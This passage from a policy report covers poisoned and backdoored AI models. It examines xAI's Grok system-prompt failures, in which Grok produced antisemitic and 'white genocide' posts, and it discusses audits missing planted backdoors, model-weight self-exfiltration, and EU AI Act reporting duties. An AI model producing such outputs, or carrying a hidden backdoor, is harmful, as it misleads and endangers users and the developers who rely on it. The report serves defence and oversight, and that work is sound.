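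The Grok incidents involved changes to the chatbot's instructions, not its training data. A chatbot's operator writes a system prompt, which the software places before each conversation. Editing this prompt changes the chatbot's behaviour immediately without changing the model's weights, so the operator can undo the damage by restoring the old text. The case is useful here because the dates of xAI's promises and the later failures are public.

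In February 2025, users found that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. They could find it because xAI did not try to keep the prompt secret. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led its engineering, wrote on X that an employee had made the change without asking anyone. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. xAI removed the instruction.

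On 14 May, 80 days after Babuschkin's explanation, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the next day that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Babuschkin had treated the February problem as one newcomer's mistake, but correcting that newcomer had not fixed it if one person could still bypass the review in May.

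xAI then promised three measures. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a monitoring team that worked day and night.

On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and posted other antisemitic messages on X. In an apology on 12 July, xAI blamed a software update that went live at about 11 p.m. on 7 July. The update had accidentally added old instructions to the prompt, including one to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, which led Grok to echo extremist users. xAI said the update was active for 16 hours and that the underlying language model was not at fault.

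| Promise made in May | Did xAI carry it out? | Would it have stopped the July failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the prompts | Yes, within days | No, if xAI's explanation is right, because the software added the old instructions separately |
| Review every prompt change | Outsiders can't tell | Only if the review also covered the software that assembles the prompt |
| Monitor answers day and night | xAI says it noticed the bad answers on the morning of 8 July | No, but a faster response would have shortened it |

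Publishing the prompt helped outsiders but may also have misled them. A few days before the failure, xAI had added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Many people blamed that line, and xAI deleted it on 8 July. xAI later attributed the failure mainly to the old instructions. Someone reading the published prompt could therefore have found a plausible cause and missed the text that xAI blamed.

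The historian Angus Johnston disputed xAI's account, saying that Grok had started one of the most widely shared antisemitic exchanges, in a thread with no earlier bigoted posts. Only xAI has the logs that could resolve the dispute.

The July failure may have had a different cause from the earlier ones. In February and May, somebody changed the prompt without permission. In July, by xAI's account, a software update had an unintended effect. A perfect rule against unauthorised edits would have prevented only the first two failures, so it would be unfair to treat July as proof that xAI broke its promise on review.

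The promises were still too narrow. xAI had fixed the route by which the bad instructions arrived in May instead of checking the complete text that reached the model. An automatic test could assemble that text exactly as the live system does, send it to the model with a few hundred ordinary and hostile posts, and block the update if the answers were unacceptable. Such a test would probably have caught all three changes if nobody could release an update without it. After July, xAI said it had added testing before release.

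Developers can make the same mistake with poisoned data. A company that finds poison from one website can block the site and consider the problem solved, even though the next batch could come from a contractor. It would learn more by testing with planted samples at every point where data enters.

### Incomplete assessments and lost reports

Poor follow-through extends beyond ByteDance and xAI. In December 2024, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, a review of the first AI risk assessments that federal agencies had written for sectors such as energy and water. The agencies had submitted all the required documents to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and every assessment identified uses of AI.

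None of them fully evaluated the level of risk, because none combined how likely a harm was with how bad it would be. As a result, none fully matched its countermeasures to its risks. GAO recommended that DHS quickly improve the guidance and template it gave the agencies, and DHS agreed.

An agency may be unable to estimate how likely a risk is, as is the case with poisoning attempts. Failing to link risks to countermeasures is harder to excuse, because linking them requires no probabilities. Until the agency states which control addresses which risk, nobody knows which risks have no control.

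Other findings never reach the people who could act on them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI lacks the reporting channels that software security has built over decades. An outside researcher who finds a flaw in a model may not know whom to tell, or may fear legal action or an account ban. Some researchers post the flaw on social media, and others tell only one company even when the same flaw affects several.

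They propose a standard report form, disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a shared system that sends each report to every affected developer. The shared system may matter most for poisoning, since several developers can train on the same poisoned page. A clear recipient for reports would also have helped the outside party who first noticed suspicious images in LAION-5B.

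The proposal mostly covers how companies receive reports. A company with a good system for receiving them can still leave a report unanswered, or close it without testing the fix.

### Five questions about a fix

The failures at these organisations suggest five questions to ask about any promised repair.

1. **Who owns it?** One named person should have to explain why the repair is late. xAI's public promises in May named no one.
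2. **When is it due?** xAI gave no dates for its new review process or its monitoring team, so in July outsiders could not tell whether either was overdue.
3. **Who else has tested it?** The person who made the repair may test only what they expect to work. ByteDance's former colleagues also allege that the intern gave them an open-source model to try while presenting it as his own project's work. Neither he nor the company had responded to that allegation when 凤凰网 published it.
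4. **Who can delay a release?** xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, on 9 July, one day after the antisemitic posts and three days before it explained them. Somebody should be able to stop a launch until the company understands what went wrong.
5. **What can outsiders check?** xAI's published prompts let anyone see part of what it had changed. ByteDance's announcements gave outsiders nothing comparable to inspect.

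The third question needs some arithmetic. Suppose a red team finds that a company's filter catches only 60% of planted poison, and the head of training data promises to raise this to 90% by 1 March. The red team then tests the filter with ten new poisoned samples and passes it if it catches at least eight. An unimproved filter would still have about a 17% chance of passing. With 50 samples and a pass mark of 40, that chance falls to about 0.2%, while a filter that catches 90% would have about a 99% chance of passing.

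The samples must be new, because an engineer can tune a filter to catch the old ones without making it better at catching other poison. The test should also cover the whole path to the user, because a published hash does little if the usual download tool doesn't check it.

These questions belong in the post-incident review, where CoSAI already recommends giving each improvement an owner and a deadline. A small company can answer them on one page. The authority to delay a release is the hardest to arrange, because whoever holds it must be willing to delay a launch that senior managers have already announced.

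### Do outsiders see only the failures?

A company could object that this evidence is badly skewed because journalists don't write about fixes that work. ByteDance and xAI are in the news because something went wrong, and for every promised fix that failed, many others may have held without being reported.

The objection is a good one, because the two incidents show that fixes can fail and how, but not how often. Suppose one company makes 200 fixes in a year and four fail, while another makes ten and four fail. Outsiders see four failures at each, although the failure rates are 2% and 40%.

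Companies have the missing numbers, and each could publish how many serious findings it recorded in a year, how many it fixed by the deadline, how many repairs passed an independent test, and how many problems came back. These totals would do little to help an attacker. But a company could look better by recording fewer findings, so outsiders would need some way to check the list of findings.

An independent auditor could do that confidentially. The auditor would first check the company's list against its red-team reports and incident logs for omissions, then retest 30 randomly chosen fixes that were supposedly finished. If all 30 held, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 10% of the company's finished fixes were faulty. If six failed, the company could no longer argue that the failures outsiders had seen were rare.

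## Government rules: would a poisoned model have to be assessed, tested and reported?

A company can refuse to let an auditor retest its repairs unless a law requires the retest. Suppose a developer finds a backdoor in a model it released six months ago. The trigger works in the laboratory, but the backdoor is not known to have harmed anyone. Did the law require the developer to assess this risk and test for it, and must the developer now report the backdoor to anyone?

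The EU's AI Act has rules on assessment, testing and reporting, and they also cover companies based elsewhere that sell in the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). One set of rules is for high-risk AI systems, which include systems for sensitive uses such as biometric identification (Annex III) and safety components of regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). Another set is for the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are separate laws with their own wording, so the EU rules don't determine a developer's obligations in those states.

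### Did the developer have to look for the backdoor?

Article 55 has applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. It requires developers to evaluate these models and protect them and their physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Developers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks "including their sources", in the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

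Whether the EU's rules on systemic risk cover a poisoned model depends on what its backdoor could do. A systemic risk stems from a model's high-impact capabilities and could cause significant harm across the EU. A backdoor that runs an attacker's commands in a coding agent used by thousands of companies would plausibly qualify, but a planted preference for one brand probably wouldn't.

The duty to evaluate a model also does not require the developer to find every flaw in it. Given how often investigators missed planted backdoors in blind audits, a developer could test conscientiously and still release a poisoned model. The cybersecurity duty has a different gap, because an attacker who posts poisoned text on a public website does not touch the developer's model or its infrastructure.

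The rules for high-risk systems are more explicit. According to SOCRadar, a security company, Article 15 lists data poisoning and model poisoning among the threats these systems must withstand, and Article 9 requires continuous risk management. Article 15 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", a phrase that fits an outside attacker better than an employee with legitimate access to the training data.

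Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Lawmakers said one reason was that technical standards were late. The standard meant to define adequate cybersecurity for AI systems, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (Slovenski inštitut za standardizacijo, 2026), was still a draft in May 2026. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) had already identified legal shortcomings in these provisions in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

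As of December 2026, the part of the Act that names data poisoning is not in force, and the part in force covers poisoning only as a possible source of a broader risk.

### A definition that waits for harm

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) quotes the definition of a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

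The discovery of the backdoor in the example is not a serious incident, because the definition includes the words "leads to" and the backdoor has not led to anything. If an attacker used the backdoor to shut down a power grid, that would be a serious incident.

The developer may still have to report if it finds a link between the backdoor and past harm. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link is enough. For example, if the backdoor sends passwords to an attacker and a customer has already lost a large sum to a password thief, the developer should check whether the two are connected, because the theft may count as serious harm to property.

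The deadline runs from the day the company becomes aware of the incident, so it may never start for a company that never searches its old logs. The general-purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with Article 55, partly addresses this problem. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), tells signatories to review media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to inform users how to report incidents.

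| Outcome | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Code of Practice (most capable general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

(Article 73 also sets a two-day limit for a "widespread infringement" of EU law and a two-day limit for any breach of fundamental-rights law that is this widespread.)

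Under Article 73, a provider must also inform the authorities of a serious incident before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. Retraining the model to repair it could hide the cause, which is another reason to copy the weights first.

The postponement did not move Article 73 itself, which formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But it seems to bind almost nobody so far. Under the amended Act, a high-risk system that is on the market before the postponed rules begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly after that date. Every system on sale in December 2026 meets the first condition. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

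### Does a security breach count without harm?

Article 55's own reporting duty for general-purpose models is in force. The Code adds a category missing from the Act's definition: "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". Exfiltration means copying the weights out of the company's systems. Such a theft may not injure anyone for months, so this category could make an event reportable before any harm occurs.

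This category can be read in two ways. Under the narrow reading, it only sets a deadline for reporting breaches that already count as serious incidents. The Code's glossary gives precedence to the Act's definitions, and the Act defines a serious incident by its harm, so a harmless breach would not qualify. Under the broad reading, a breach must be reported even if it causes no harm, since otherwise the drafters had little reason to list it beside death and damage to infrastructure. A cautious developer would follow the broad reading, because an unnecessary report is less trouble than a dispute with the regulator.

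Even on the broad reading, the Code may not cover poisoning, because it covers cases where the model's involvement "led to" the breach, and in a poisoning attack the breach comes first and changes the model. The reference to exfiltration suggests that this order may not matter, since a model whose weights are stolen is also the target of the attack. If so, whether a dormant backdoor is covered depends on how the attacker planted it.

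| How the backdoor got in | Reportable on the broad reading? |
|---|---|
| An outsider broke into the training system and changed the data or weights | Probably, within five days |
| An employee misused ordinary access | Perhaps, if misuse of access counts as a breach |
| An attacker put text on public websites | Probably not, since nobody broke into anything |
| The developer doesn't know | Only if it has good reason to suspect a break-in |

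Users face the same danger in all four cases. Other developers most need to hear about the third case, because they may have crawled the same websites, but it is the least likely to produce an incident report.

### The slower route to the regulator

The AI Office, the European Commission's unit for enforcing the Act, could still learn of the backdoor through another document, the Model Report that signatories must give it. This report explains why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable. They must update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" that explanation. The Code's examples include near misses, changes in a model's behaviour and developments that cast doubt on earlier tests. A dangerous backdoor that the developer's tests had missed fits the last example well, however it got into the model.

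A signatory with one of the most capable models would have to inform the AI Office if the backdoor undermined its safety case. But the company itself judges whether the safety case still holds, and might argue that the danger is acceptable because humans approve risky commands.

The update can also take a long time. The Code gives the company "a reasonable amount of time" to complete it and five business days after internal approval to share it. A serious incident report, by contrast, is due within days of discovery, followed by updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution. A repair that required five months of new pretraining would mean about five interim reports. For the dormant backdoor, the AI Office might receive one revised document several weeks after the discovery.

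Both routes depend on a code that companies choose to sign. The European Union describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", but a company that refuses to sign must still meet Article 55 in some other way. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant developers have signed.

According to the same page, the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand information and access to a model, order a recall, or fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. But the AI Office calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps the stronger powers for cases where discussions are not enough. A developer that disclosed a backdoor late would therefore probably face discussions before a fine. This approach encourages developers to be open, but outsiders may learn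 little about how well the rules work if most problems are settled in private.

The 2026 amendments also let the AI Office make a company's promises legally binding during an investigation of an AI system under its supervision. If the company breaks them, the AI Office can reopen the case and impose fines or daily penalties. It must publish these decisions. The power covers systems built into very large online platforms, so promises like those xAI made about Grok in May 2025 could become enforceable if a similar failure broke a rule of the Act.

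### What the voluntary guidance adds

Security agencies have given more specific advice on poisoned data than the Act contains, but following it is optional. The joint guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre published in May 2025 with US, British and New Zealand agencies covers three risks:

- the data supply chain, where an organisation relies on data or models that others collected or trained;
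- maliciously modified data, which is the agencies' term for poisoning;
- data drift, where the data a system encounters gradually changes.

Its ten general measures include tracking where data came from, checking hashes, encrypting data, restricting access and repeating the risk assessment regularly. Under one measure, the person who changes a dataset should digitally sign the new version. In an insider case, investigators would then know whom to ask about each change.

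The guidance also advises organisations to consider requiring anyone who supplies them with a dataset or model to certify formally that it is free from "known compromised data". The developer in the example could have honestly signed such a certificate on the day of release, but not after finding the poison. A well-drafted contract would then require it to tell customers who hold the old certificate about the dormant backdoor.

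This would warn customers sooner than the Model Report, which goes to a regulator. It would not warn other developers who have the same data, and the word "known" gives suppliers a reason not to look for problems. A customer should therefore ask what tests the supplier ran as well as what it found.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is also voluntary. It names data poisoning as one of the risks that make AI different from other software. The government wants the code to become the basis of an international standard.

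### Exercises, security levels and a warning centre

Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US government do more without first imposing a general licensing or reporting regime. They mainly propose a programme in which expert teams attack AI companies with the companies' consent. Intelligence agencies would try to break into the training systems, while private security firms would be given some access and try to poison a model. This division makes sense because few teams are good at both breaking into systems and poisoning models.

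The private firms would attack a copy of the training system, because an attack could ruin a real training run. They would begin with full access and knowledge of the defences, then repeat the exercise with less of each. This would show how much protection a company needs to stop the attack. One or two companies would volunteer in the first year and two or three more in the second. By the third year, participation could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts or critical-infrastructure status.

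Banerjee and Aarne say they don't know how to run such an exercise for poisoned pretraining data. A test has to follow the poison through all of training, which is too expensive to repeat at full scale. A company could still test its filters with planted samples and use small models to see whether a backdoor survives, though this would leave some doubt about the full-size model.

They also want NIST to write voluntary standards with three levels of protection, based on the attacker's resources. The lowest would defend against about ten professionals with up to $1 million, and the highest against 1,000 people with close to $1 billion. An attacker's budget is a reasonable guide to the risk of a break-in but a poor guide to the risk of web poisoning, because poisoning some web datasets costs $1,000 or less. An attacker far below the lowest level could therefore succeed against a company that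 had secured its computers but neglected its data sources.

Banerjee and Aarne's proposed centre, where developers, data-centre operators and security agencies would share information about threats, comes closest to solving the problem of dormant backdoors. Companies already share some information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. But Banerjee and Aarne argue that antitrust protections for sharing security information may not cover data poisoning, because details of training data can be commercially sensitive. They therefore want an explicit legal exemption. Without one, a company's lawyers might reasonably advise it not to share the names of poisoned websites.

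### Should a dormant backdoor be reportable?

The best argument for mandatory reporting is that a warning could keep competitors from training on the same poisoned pages, but voluntary sharing is least reliable here because the company that found the poison gains nothing from helping them.

Reports would also help to estimate how likely a poisoning attempt is, which risk assessments currently lack, if developers also reported how many models they had examined without finding poisoning.

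One objection to reporting a backdoor is that the attacker might hear of the discovery and use the backdoor before the developer can remove it, and others might try the trigger on copies of the model. This is a good reason not to publish the trigger immediately, but a weak objection to a confidential report. The Code's incident reports go to the AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities. Models with public weights are harder to handle, because the developer can't repair other people's copies and has to warn their owners. The developer could announce which versions are affected and what the backdoor does, while withholding the trigger.

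False alarms are a more serious problem, since a scan can flag many harmless models for each poisoned one. A law that required a report for every alarm would make the useful warnings hard to find and encourage companies to stop scanning. The duty to report should begin only when the developer can reproduce the hidden behaviour and has evidence that somebody planted it. That threshold would miss some real cases, particularly when nobody finds the trigger.

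Paperwork is also a burden, and the Code's form is poorly suited to a dormant backdoor. The developer would have to leave the fields for the resulting harm and the victims blank, and would eventually have to provide a full analysis of the cause. A first warning needs only the affected model, the behaviour, the suspected source and the dates when the developer collected the data. Companies may also fear that a report will be used against them in court. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but this may not stop a customer from suing.

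On balance, a narrow duty to report confirmed backdoors confidentially seems worthwhile. The regulator would also have to tell other developers the suspected source of the poisoned data without naming the company that reported it, a step the Code's incident-reporting rules don't provide for. Otherwise, the next developer will still train on the same pages.
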